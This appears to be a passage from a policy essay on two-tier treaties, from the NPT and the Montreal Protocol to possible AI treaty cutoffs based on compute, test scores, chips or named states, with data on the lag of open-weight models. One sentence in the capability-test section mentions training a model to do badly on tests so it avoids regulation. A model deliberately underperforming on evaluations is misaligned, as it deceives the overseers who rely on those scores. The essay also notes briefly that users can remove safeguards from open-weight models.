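Security guarantees can fail in the same way. Verdier writes that Moscow's promises lost credibility in the late 1980s, and that North Korea, Iraq and Iran then sped up their nuclear programmes. American guarantees have lasted longer. Bell and colleagues (2023) attribute the success of American policy partly to American military, economic and nuclear-industrial power, and partly to a domestic consensus that made American promises believable for decades. A state that has given up the bomb in return for protection has to judge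 whether that power and consensus will last.

Some analysts think the arrangement is now weakening. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, published in January 2026, warns that rivalry between the United States, China and Russia is eroding the cooperation on which the treaty depended. The 2026 review conference failed after its president offered four drafts, partly because governments could not agree on how to describe Iran's obligations. The think tank BASIC thinks a deeper problem is that governments increasingly treat the treaty's duties as separable. A non-nuclear state has less reason to keep its side of the exchange if it believes the nuclear powers have dropped theirs. So far, no other non-nuclear state has followed North Korea in leaving the treaty.

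### Closed groups and gradual admission

Founders can also choose whom to let in, and when. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom compared inviting every state at the start with a sequential approach, in which the few states that most want to cooperate begin and admit others as they become willing to accept the rules. They argue that the sequential approach often leads to deeper cooperation, because the early members set demanding rules before reluctant states have a vote.

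An imaginary case shows how the order in which states join can matter. Nine states with equal emissions want cuts of 90, 80, 70 per cent and so on down to 10. Members can change the required cut by a two-thirds vote, and they move it in small steps. If all nine start together with no required cut, they will stop at 40 per cent, because only five of them want to go further. If the three that want the deepest cuts start alone, they will reach 80 per cent. Once the other six join, they can lower the requirement, but only to 60 per cent, because only five states want a smaller cut than that.

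| Who belongs | Required cut | Fall in all nine states' emissions |
|---|---|---|
| The three keenest only | 80 per cent | 27 per cent |
| All nine from the start | 40 per cent | 40 per cent |
| The three keenest, then the other six | 60 per cent | 60 per cent |

The closed group has the strictest rule but achieves the least, since two thirds of the emissions are outside it. Gradual admission achieves the most here, provided that the last six states join. The most reluctant of them wants a cut of 10 per cent but must accept 60 to join, so the founders need to offer it something else or leave it worse off if it stays out.

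The big economic agreements of the 1940s started with broad membership. Gilligan points out that the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the WTO, admitted India in 1948, when India was among the most protectionist states in the world, and later gave former colonies easy membership. The International Monetary Fund opened in 1946 with 39 members, and its framers showed little concern for whether each one supported stable exchange rates. Yet GATT members went on to cut tariffs a long way, which counts against the idea that only a select group can make deep commitments. Broad membership may still become a problem later. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* examines whether the GATT and WTO became less able to promote cooperation as they grew, given that they decide by consensus, which lets any member, new or old, block a new rule.

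Small groups don't always agree either, as the nuclear exporters' quarrel of the late 1970s showed. But the Nuclear Suppliers Group gained from admitting newcomers. It had added 38 countries by 2008, and Verdier notes that many exporters without nuclear weapons came to share the nuclear powers' aims. Each exporter that joined also left one fewer seller for countries trying to evade the rules.

Entry conditions slow joining, at least at first. Under the Antarctic Treaty, no newcomer earned a vote in the first sixteen years. A treaty with a closed upper tier and an open lower one can gain members faster, since states joining the lower tier have no test to pass. But those states can never move up, so the founders must find other ways to keep them in for as long as the treaty lasts.

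When a treaty covers a dangerous capability, the condition for joining the upper tier matters more than how quickly countries can join it. Antarctica's voting members ask newcomers to do research before they get a vote, which harms nobody. If the nuclear-weapon states had offered their own status to any country that carried out a test, they would have rewarded the act the Non-Proliferation Treaty was written to prevent. They could safely offer technology or a say in export rules in return for restraint, though India's 2008 exemption from nuclear export rules secured only part of the restraint they wanted.

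## What a two-tier order costs in legitimacy

A state can obey a treaty it thinks is unfair. Ian Hurd (1999), in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, distinguishes three reasons for obeying a rule: fear of punishment, self-interest, and a belief that the rule deserves obedience. That belief is legitimacy in the descriptive sense. It is hard to observe, because a government that joined the NPT for reactor fuel looks much like one that joined because it thought the treaty was fair.

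A rule is legitimate in the normative sense if it deserves obedience. Governments can misjudge this by accepting an unjust treaty out of habit or by resenting the best treaty available. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, 2006) suggests judging an international institution by whether it avoids serious injustice, does more good than any feasible alternative, and lives up to its own procedures and declared goals. The NPT's defenders mostly rely on the comparison with alternatives, and its critics on the gap between its declared goals and its record.

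### Three complaints about the tiers

Critics who call a tiered treaty unfair may mean that the line between the tiers is arbitrary, that the inequality never ends, or that the favoured states have not met their own obligations, and each complaint needs a separate answer.

The NPT's exact date made no difference to which states qualified, but its test is easier to attack. A state qualified by exploding a nuclear bomb, which is no measure of how responsible it is or how much danger it faces. The Montreal Protocol's ceiling of 0.3 kilograms of consumption per head is almost as arbitrary, but unlike the NPT, the protocol let a country qualify later by consuming less, as South Korea did.

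The two treaties differ more on permanence. A non-nuclear state cannot earn entry to the NPT's upper tier or gain it by waiting, so the inequality ends only if the five nuclear-weapon states disarm. The first draft of the 2026 review conference's final document included the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not let the five keep their weapons indefinitely. According to the United Nations, that principle was gone by the fourth draft. Developing-country status under the Montreal Protocol has no end date either, but each delay granted to developing countries does. The limit on CFCs reached zero in 1996 for developed countries and in 2010 for developing ones, which ended the difference.

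Whether the nuclear powers have done their part depends on the year from which reductions are measured. The world had about 40,000 nuclear warheads when the NPT opened for signature in 1968, about 70,000 in the mid-1980s and 12,187 in January 2026. The total has fallen by more than four fifths from its peak, but the arsenals grew for almost twenty years after the nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament. *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* (Wan 2026) points out that reductions have stagnated over the past decade. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor. By contrast, developed countries cut first and quickly under the Montreal Protocol, so developing countries have complained mainly about money.

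### "Nuclear apartheid"

Indian officials have called the nuclear order a form of apartheid since the late 1960s, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Think Again*. The best-known version of the argument is *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh 1998), which defended India's tests of May 1998 to American readers. Jaswant Singh was then a senior adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee.

Singh mainly demands consistency. The nuclear powers say that deterrence keeps them safe. "If nuclear deterrence works in the West," Singh asks, "why won't it work in India?" He says that since independence India has sought either global disarmament or equal security for all. In his view, the treaty delivered neither, because it legitimized the weapons of the Security Council's five permanent members while they preached disarmament to everyone else. The end of the Cold War had not changed this, and India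 still had nuclear-armed neighbours in China and Pakistan. A different cutoff date would not have resolved Singh's complaint, which is about permanence and broken promises.

If deterrence entitles India to a bomb, it also entitles Iran and Bangladesh to one. India did not want the argument extended that far, and in 2008 it pledged to withhold enrichment technology from states that lacked it.

Other critics focus on the reasons given for the division. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Other in the Western Imagination* (1999), collected Western arguments against letting poorer countries have the bomb. These countries were supposedly too poor to afford it, too unstable to deter one another, too unskilled to keep it safe and too politically immature to be trusted with it. Gusterson found the same failings in the established nuclear powers. American bombers, for example,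 broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and Spain in 1966, and hydrogen bombs fell on both. An essay from the Minaret of Freedom Institute (1998) made a similar charge from an African standpoint, calling the five "nuclear Brahmins" after India's highest caste.

The tiers do not follow race exactly, since China is in the upper one and Canada, Germany and Sweden are in the lower. But Canada and Germany are under American nuclear protection, which India never had. Shampa Biswas (2001), in *"Nuclear Apartheid" as Political Position*, agreed that the phrase points to a real racial hierarchy in world politics. She also argued that India's Hindu nationalist government used the phrase to rally Indians behind the bomb and distract from exclusion at home.

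Nina Tannenwald extended the complaint beyond India in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2013). She argued that governments weigh fairness as well as security when deciding how far to support the treaty, and that slow disarmament has weakened the treaty's standing among states that do not want a bomb. Strobe Talbott, who negotiated with Singh for the United States after India's tests, also thought the grievance mattered. In a 2016 book chapter published by Brookings, he called the tests a result of "long-festering differences" over the rules.

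### The defence of the division

Defenders of the Non-Proliferation Treaty reply that it didn't create the inequality, because five states had tested a bomb by 1967 and the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state recorded that fact. This answers the charge, but the drafters also gave those five states legal advantages that recording who had the bomb did not require. The five have no duty to accept inspection, and each can veto an amendment.

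A better defence compares the treaty with what might have happened without it. NTI's *Risky Business*, from an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, credits the treaty and the system around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), though critical of the five, calls the record on proliferation impressive by historical standards. The statistical evidence on the treaty's contribution is disputed but leans towards some effect.

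This defence is also a reply to Singh. Suppose deterrence works equally well for every pair of nuclear-armed states, and each pair has a one in a thousand chance of nuclear war in a given year. Five states make ten pairs, with a total yearly risk of about 1 per cent, while 25 states make 300 pairs, with a risk of about 26 per cent. The true figures would be lower because most real pairs have no quarrel, but the risk grows with the number of nuclear-armed states even if each new one is as careful as the last. This is a reason to have few nuclear powers, but it is not a reason for them to be these five, so Gusterson's criticism of that choice still applies.

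Defenders also appeal to consent. Nearly every state joined, and in 1995 the members agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely. Graham and Shaw (1998) attribute that decision partly to a shared belief that more nuclear-weapon states would harm international security. Graham had worked on the American campaign for the extension, so he had reason to believe that members acted from conviction. Some states joined willingly, for protection from their neighbours, but others signed under pressure. The 1995 extension also came with promises about disarmament and the Middle East that remain largely unfulfilled. Consent given in exchange for promises carries less weight when the promises aren't kept. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain* similarly argues that one-sided restraint weakens the treaty's political legitimacy but not its legal force.

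### Whether unfairness changes behaviour

Resentment of a two-tier treaty can stop members from strengthening it, even when the resentment is too weak to make anyone leave. No state has left the Non-Proliferation Treaty since North Korea in 2003, but withdrawals are a poor measure of resentment because leaving does a state so much harm. Suppose staying is worth 40 to a state, minus 5 for its resentment, and leaving is worth 30. The state stays. Now other members propose stricter inspections that would make it safer, a gain worth 3. If accepting another one-sided duty adds 5 to its resentment, it refuses.

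Brazil seems to fit this pattern. Its 2008 defence strategy rules out any new duties under the NPT until the nuclear powers make progress on disarmament, and it has not accepted the Additional Protocol, which allows wider inspections. However, Brazil enriches uranium and is developing a nuclear-powered submarine, and it has commercial and military reasons to keep inspectors at a distance. The lack of progress on disarmament might be its motive for refusing the protocol, or just a respectable excuse.

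Researchers disagree about whether disarmament by the nuclear powers wins cooperation from everyone else, a more general version of this question that they call linkage. Disarmament could do so by reciprocating a concession, making the bomb less prestigious, or helping officials who oppose a weapons programme win arguments at home. But deep cuts might frighten allies that rely on American protection into building their own bombs. Christopher Ford, an American official who worked on non-proliferation under two presidents, doubted what he called the "credibility thesis", the idea that a lack of progress on disarmament is the main obstacle to cooperation.

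Jeffrey Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, reviewed the arguments on each side and the available cases. He concluded that there is probably a link between disarmament and nonproliferation, but a modest one, because most governments care more about other things, such as their own security. His method suits a question with many possible causes, but it can't measure how much each one matters.

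Matthew Kroenig (2016), in *US Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, tested the idea statistically. He compared the size of the American arsenal with several outcomes, including whether other states explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons, whether suppliers exported sensitive technology, and how members of the Security Council voted on non-proliferation. He found no relationship between arsenal size and any of these outcomes.

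That result is evidence against the simple claim that every warhead scrapped brings some cooperation. It is weaker evidence about good faith. The size of the American arsenal in any year is the same for all countries, so the test depends on a few dozen years in which much else changed. The United States also dismantled thousands of warheads in the 1990s without committing to a date for dismantling the rest, and the critics object to the lack of that commitment.

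Rebecca Davis Gibbons (2022), in *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, used interviews and case studies to study why some governments accept non-proliferation duties more readily than others. She found that closeness to the United States mattered a great deal. Regardless of what was happening to nuclear arsenals, friendly states needed little persuasion, while others needed inducements or pressure.

The closest thing to an experiment began in April 2009, when President Barack Obama gave a speech committing the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons. North Korea tested a bomb within two months. Obama signed New START a year after the speech, and in May 2010 the NPT review conference agreed on a final document, which the previous conference had failed to do. Governments that already supported the treaty became easier to work with, but North Korea, which was determined to have the bomb,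 was not swayed. This is roughly what Knopf's conclusion would predict. Even the diplomatic gain is open to doubt. The Hudson Institute's *The 2010 NPT Review Conference Final Document* (2010) objected that reaching an agreement is "no particular success" in itself.

### The review conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026

No review conference has agreed on a final document since 2010. A different kind of dispute blocked agreement at each conference, though commentators often cite the deadlocks as proof that the exchange between the tiers is failing.

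| Year | Disputed text | Who objected | Non-nuclear states and the disarmament text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | A conference by March 2016 on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | United States, Britain, Canada | Many disliked it, but none seemed ready to block it |
| 2022 | The occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine | Russia | Most were disappointed, but all would have accepted it |
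| 2026 | A statement that Iran can never seek or acquire nuclear weapons | Iran, while the United States insisted on keeping it | Unclear, because the president never asked for a decision |

In 2015 the American negotiator Rose Gottemoeller called the timetable for the Middle East conference unrealistic, according to Physics Today's *Nonproliferation treaty talks end in acrimony* (2015). The draft document also seemed to let that conference go ahead even if the region's states could not agree on an agenda. Disarmament dominated the four weeks of debate, but CNS's *Dominated by Nuclear Disarmament Debates, the NPT Review Conference Fails* (2015) reports that no non-nuclear delegation appeared ready to block the document over it.

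The same thing happened seven years later. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Outcome Highlights Deficit in Disarmament Diplomacy, Divisions Between Nuclear Rivals* reports that the five nuclear powers rejected specific, time-bound commitments behind closed doors. Cuba's delegate condemned the weak disarmament text in the closing debate. Yet Mukhatzhanova (2022) found in *10th NPT Review Conference* that every party except Russia was prepared to join the consensus, apparently to shore up the treaty.

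The 2026 conference is harder to classify. Its president, Do Hung Viet, said that nobody had blocked consensus, because he saw there was none and never put the document forward. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that Iran rejected the sentence about itself and wanted to restore an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its nuclear facilities. But delegates also disagreed about North Korea and Zaporizhzhia, and Chatham House thinks another issue might have prevented consensus if Iran had not.

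Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes all three failures to a deadlock over a single regional issue. Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, blame structural problems in the treaty that have worsened for decades. Goodman's account better explains why there was no document, but Sethi and Samudra better explain why the document would have been so weak, because they followed its wording from draft to draft.

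In 2010 the parties expressed concern about the consequences of "any use" of nuclear weapons. The third draft of 2026 changed this to "the use", and the fourth to "nuclear war", which leaves out a single strike. Mexico's delegate said the change trivialised the use of nuclear weapons. In the passage about carrying out Article VI, "urge" became "call on". The five nuclear-weapon states would only recall their 2000 promise to eliminate their arsenals, and with a qualifying phrase. They disagreed about nearly everything else, but the Arms Control Association reports that they worked together to remove specific commitments. The final draft asked only for "constructive dialogue" that might help later talks. The United States also wanted to delete a call to ratify the test-ban treaty, but the other states managed to keep it.

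The regional disputes are partly connected to the tiers. Arab states pressed for the Middle East conference because Israel has nuclear weapons outside the treaty, and because the 1995 promise of a zone had helped secure the treaty's extension. Iran's delegates could complain that two nuclear-armed states had bombed a non-nuclear one. The Zaporizhzhia dispute has much less to do with the tiers, since Russia's objection arose from its war, and any other state could have objected in the same way under the consensus rule.

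Earlier conferences failed more directly over disarmament. In 1980 and 1990 the parties deadlocked mainly over the nuclear powers' refusal to ban all tests. States without nuclear weapons now seem less willing to block a document over disarmament, perhaps because they fear for the treaty. The loss of legitimacy shows in members' lower expectations of the meetings. After the 2026 conference, the American delegate suggested that the review process might have lost its relevance, and Wan fears the same for the treaty as a whole.

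### The prohibition treaty

Non-nuclear states that had given up on the review conferences wrote their own treaty. In 2013 and 2014, Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted meetings on what nuclear explosions do to people, where support grew for a complete ban. On 7 July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons at the UN. The Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained. The nuclear powers and nearly all their allies stayed away.

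The treaty took effect in January 2021. It forbids every party to make, keep, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, with no tiers or cutoff date. A nuclear-armed state may join before it has disarmed if it follows a fixed plan for destroying its weapons. In 2022 the parties set a ten-year limit for that destruction, which can be extended. This arrangement is closer to Montreal's grace period than to the NPT's permanent division.

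The treaty had 101 signatories and parties by its first review conference, which closed on 4 December 2026, according to Parke (2026) in *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review*. None of the nine nuclear-armed states is among them, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026). The conference's president came from South Africa, which had dismantled its own bombs. *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that the treaty's members adopted a declaration rejecting "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence". They also agreed on nine decisions, one of which creates a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but they put off a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

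The treaty's members reached consensus in five days, six months after the NPT conference had failed to do so in four weeks. Agreement was easier because the states that would have to give something up were absent, and the treaty has not removed any warheads.

Opponents of the new treaty argue that it undermines the NPT. Supporters answer that it is a rare example of states carrying out Article VI, and Project Ploughshares' *2022 NPT Review Conference fails to deliver* adds that nothing in the NPT requires states to pursue disarmament only through it. So far the supporters have the stronger case, since no state has left the NPT for the new treaty. The main harm to the five nuclear powers is that about half of the NPT's members now formally support a rule that makes arsenals like theirs unlawful for any state that accepts it. This is about the clearest sign available of lost legitimacy in the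 descriptive sense, because these governments gained no technology or protection by signing and annoyed some powerful friends.

### Why Montreal's tiers drew less resentment

The Montreal Protocol's unequal terms also caused resentment at first. But India and China joined soon after the 1990 London meeting, and later disputes have mostly been about funding and dates.

Part of the explanation must be that the Montreal Protocol favoured the weaker countries, whereas the NPT favours the strongest. But the 1987 text already favoured developing countries, and the two largest still stayed out. Favouring weaker countries may also only shift the resentment to stronger ones. The Kyoto Protocol spared poorer countries too, and the US Senate opposed any such arrangement.

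The delay was also temporary, but under the 1987 terms the inequality in consumption would have outlasted it. Developed countries then consumed about a kilogram of CFCs per head, so halving that would have left them with about 0.5. A developing country starting from the ceiling of 0.3 would have come down to 0.15. When the parties agreed in London to phase CFCs out completely, they gave both groups the same final limit of zero.

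The London meeting also created the Multilateral Fund, which probably helped to persuade China and India. The final limit changed at the same meeting, so we cannot use timing to separate the two effects. Later events slightly favor funding as the explanation, because after 1990 developing countries threatened delay when they thought funding was short, as Malaysia did, and rarely because rich countries had done too little.

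The chemicals were also replaceable. A country that gave up CFCs could keep its refrigerators, and the Fund could calculate the extra cost. The parties gave the longest delays for HFCs to countries with a fast-growing need for cooling, most of them very hot, which suggests that the difficulty of replacing a substance affects how much time states demand. Nuclear weapons have no such replacement. A security guarantee comes closest, but it depends on another government keeping its word for decades. Ukraine received fuel, aid and security assurances in exchange for its warheads, and its grievance since 2014 has been that Russia broke those assurances.

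Replacement matters more because one state's nuclear weapons make another less safe. Brazil's only loss from India's ten extra years of making CFCs was some damage to the ozone layer they shared. Pakistan had to see an Indian bomb as a threat to itself. A fund on the Montreal model could pay a non-nuclear state for the reactors or research it gives up, but the state would still face the same armed neighbour.

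## What an AI cutoff would measure, and how fast capability spreads

The Non-Proliferation Treaty classifies states by whether they had tested a nuclear device before its cutoff date. Other governments can usually detect a nuclear test. Training an AI model takes weeks or months inside a data centre, and outsiders may never learn that it happened. An AI treaty with a cutoff date would therefore need a different criterion for its upper tier, such as a threshold for training compute, a score on capability tests, a quantity of chips or a list of names.

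### A training-compute line

Suppose the upper tier includes any state whose developers have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, from the American company xAI, took 5 × 10²⁶, so the United States would qualify. Its estimates for Chinese models are lower, at 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. On these figures, China would fall below a cutoff of 10²⁶ but meet one of 10²⁵. Epoch AI labels the Grok and Qwen figures speculative.

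The training-compute cutoff would also separate models of nearly equal ability. Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on it and Grok 4 scores 147, although Grok 4 took about 86 times as much training compute.

Inspectors cannot determine a model's training compute from the finished model, so they would need the developer's records. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computing work and the chip-hours used. They argue that a basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. Logging would work better for future training runs than for past ones, for which inspectors would depend on whatever records the company had kept.

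A compute line goes stale because developers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured this with the equation

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*,

where *C* is capability, *F* is training compute, *k* is how much capability rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the developer's methods. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, because each family used a single recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six. Over two years that makes about 36.

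The table starts with a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today. It also includes the slower, threefold rate used in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The last column assumes each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for 100 days.

| Years from now | Compute needed, threefold yearly gain | Compute needed, sixfold yearly gain | Chips needed, sixfold yearly gain |
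|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 130 |

Drafters could lower the threshold every year to keep up. But after three years at the sixfold rate, inspectors would have to monitor anyone with 130 chips, and a university could own that many.

The rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no gain to fiftyfold a year. In image recognition, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the compute needed to reach the same performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about threefold every two years. Davidson (2026) says in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. If so, a latecomer with few chips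 gains less than the average rate suggests.

Even so, some leading models already fall below 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic has since June proposed regulating large developers from 10²⁵ instead. If the computation needed for a given result falls sixfold each year, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fall below that threshold too in about fifteen months.

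### A score on capability tests

A capability score is closer to a nuclear test, because it measures what a model did rather than what went into it. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's index when OpenAI released it in August 2025, higher than any earlier model. If drafters had set the cutoff at 150, only the United States would have qualified that day. In April 2026 Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, scored about 152. From then on anyone could download a qualifying model, so the treaty would have had to base qualification on training such a model rather than having one.

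Testers can only test models they have access to. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic has three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model scores well above Anthropic's best released model. A developer that wanted to avoid a regulated tier could also train a model to do badly on the tests.

Test scores have error margins, so those near the cutoff would cause disputes. When CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 with its British counterpart, it had to estimate the model's overall cyber skill from one set of 41 tasks, and the result was less certain than for other models.

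Tests also become less useful as models approach full marks, often within a few years and sometimes within months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging all models by one fixed set of tests. The evaluation group METR finds that skills useful for AI research are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). A technical body could replace old tests with new ones, but it would then have to decide which new score matches the old threshold. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing scale has units of constant size, so a ten-point gap may mean a large difference one year and a small one the next.

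In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) welcomes the idea but notes that loss doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore have very different capabilities.

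### A quantity of chips

Chips are physical objects, and large data centres use enough land and electricity for outsiders to find them. A cutoff at 29,000 recent chips, enough for the first row of the table, would admit the United States and China. It could also admit a country that hosts a foreign company's data centre but has never trained a leading model. Drafters would have to decide whether to attribute such chips to the country that hosts them, the company that owns them or the customer who rents them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that large training runs take talented researchers as well as chips.

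A chip count becomes outdated as methods and chips improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing per dollar grows about 1.3 times a year. Together with a sixfold annual gain from better methods, that would cut the cost of a $100 million training run to about $1.6 million in two years.

### A list of names

A list is the easiest test to check. It could name the United States and China, or companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and Moonshot. The White House has done something similar on a small scale, with a voluntary framework to review certain closed models for cyber risk. Open-weight models spread most easily, but the framework leaves them out, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

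Lists of companies quickly become outdated. At the end of 2024, Alibaba and DeepSeek had the highest Chinese scores in Epoch AI's index, and Moonshot was not in it. By July 2026, an analyst interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* considered Moonshot's Kimi K3 the likely leader in China. A list of states would last longer, but it would not settle which state a company belongs to. Epoch AI, for example, lists Google DeepMind under both Britain and the United States.

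### How far capability has spread

Researchers usually measure the spread of capability by how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a combined index, finds the first public closed model that reached it, and counts the days between the two. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for Epoch AI, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), cover only cyber skills.

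| Source | Models compared with the closed frontier | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, on average | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Open-weight models, by length of task | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
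| Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber skills | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber skills | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | April 2026 | About 8 months |

How far open-weight models lag depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind on CAISI's tests but only five on AISI's short cyber tasks. The lag also depends on the date, because it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

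It is hard to tell whether the gap is closing. Raschka's figures for the gap at release are 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in 2026. In cyber skills, AISI found a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so its latest figure is an improvement for open-weight models. But AISI cautions that open-weight models may not match the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026. All these comparisons leave out unreleased closed models, so the leading labs are probably further ahead than the table shows.

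The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the same figures suggest a gap of roughly three to eight months between China and the United States. Finke assumes seven. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that American export controls may widen the gap to as much as nine months.

Chinese developers may also have narrowed the gap by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of doing this with an Anthropic model. If he is right, the capability spread through an ordinary online service, without anyone exporting the weights.

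Few other countries have developers near the frontier, though many more can use a strong model. In Epoch AI's data up to December 2025, the best model from outside the United States, Britain and China was France's Mistral Medium 3, with 135 points. The leader had 154, and an American model had reached 135 in September 2024. The best of the United Arab Emirates' Falcon models in the data scored 111 in 2023. Mozilla reports that a public consortium in Switzerland has trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code.

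### Why a model is harder to contain than a warhead

Governments own nuclear warheads, but private companies train and hold most of the leading AI models. A treaty binds the government, which has to control the company through domestic law. The company may have customers and data centres in many countries. Like nuclear negotiators, drafters would also face the question of what counts as possession, for example when a government rents a foreign model or downloads an open-weight one.

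Weights are also easy to copy. Ukraine no longer had its warheads after it sent them to Russia, but a company that hands over a model's weights still has them unless it deletes every copy, and no inspector can be sure it has done so. Copying a file uses up no material, so AI inspectors would have nothing like South Africa's enriched uranium to account for.

A developer cannot recall a published model, monitor its users or ban them, and users can remove the safeguards, as AISI notes. Running the model may also cost very little. AISI estimates that one long attempt at a simulated cyberattack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

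A cutoff could still work, mainly because few companies can supply advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. China makes its own AI chips, but its developers still want American ones. A state with few chips can run a downloaded model, but it cannot run millions of copies or easily train the next one.

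How long this advantage lasts depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) saw Anthropic's disclosure as bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because unmonitored clusters might soon be enough. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had described only "most" of its models, and that the strongest may have used more compute. If one of those took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and better methods now save two thirds, a rival still needs 10²⁶. That takes 29,000 chips running for 100 days, which is hard to hide today. A year later, at the sixfold rate, it would take 4,800 chips if the rival learns the new methods. Chip controls can therefore slow rivals in building the next model, but they do little about models that people have already downloaded.

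### A rush before an AI cutoff

A state's reason to hurry depends partly on its chance of qualifying in time, which for AI could be high. Suppose governments announce that any state that has a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations twelve months from now will join the upper tier. A company with 10,000 chips could finish such a training run in about 290 days, at a cost of roughly $140 million if we assume $2 per chip-hour. If the run has a 90% chance of success, a government should pay for it if it values the status at more than about $155 million, which is little for a permanent strategic privilege.

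A nuclear device had to explode to count, but a compute threshold would measure only the operations used in training, so a state could qualify by wastefully training a poor model. A threshold based on test scores would avoid that problem, but it would give developers a reason to cut their safety checks short to finish before the date.

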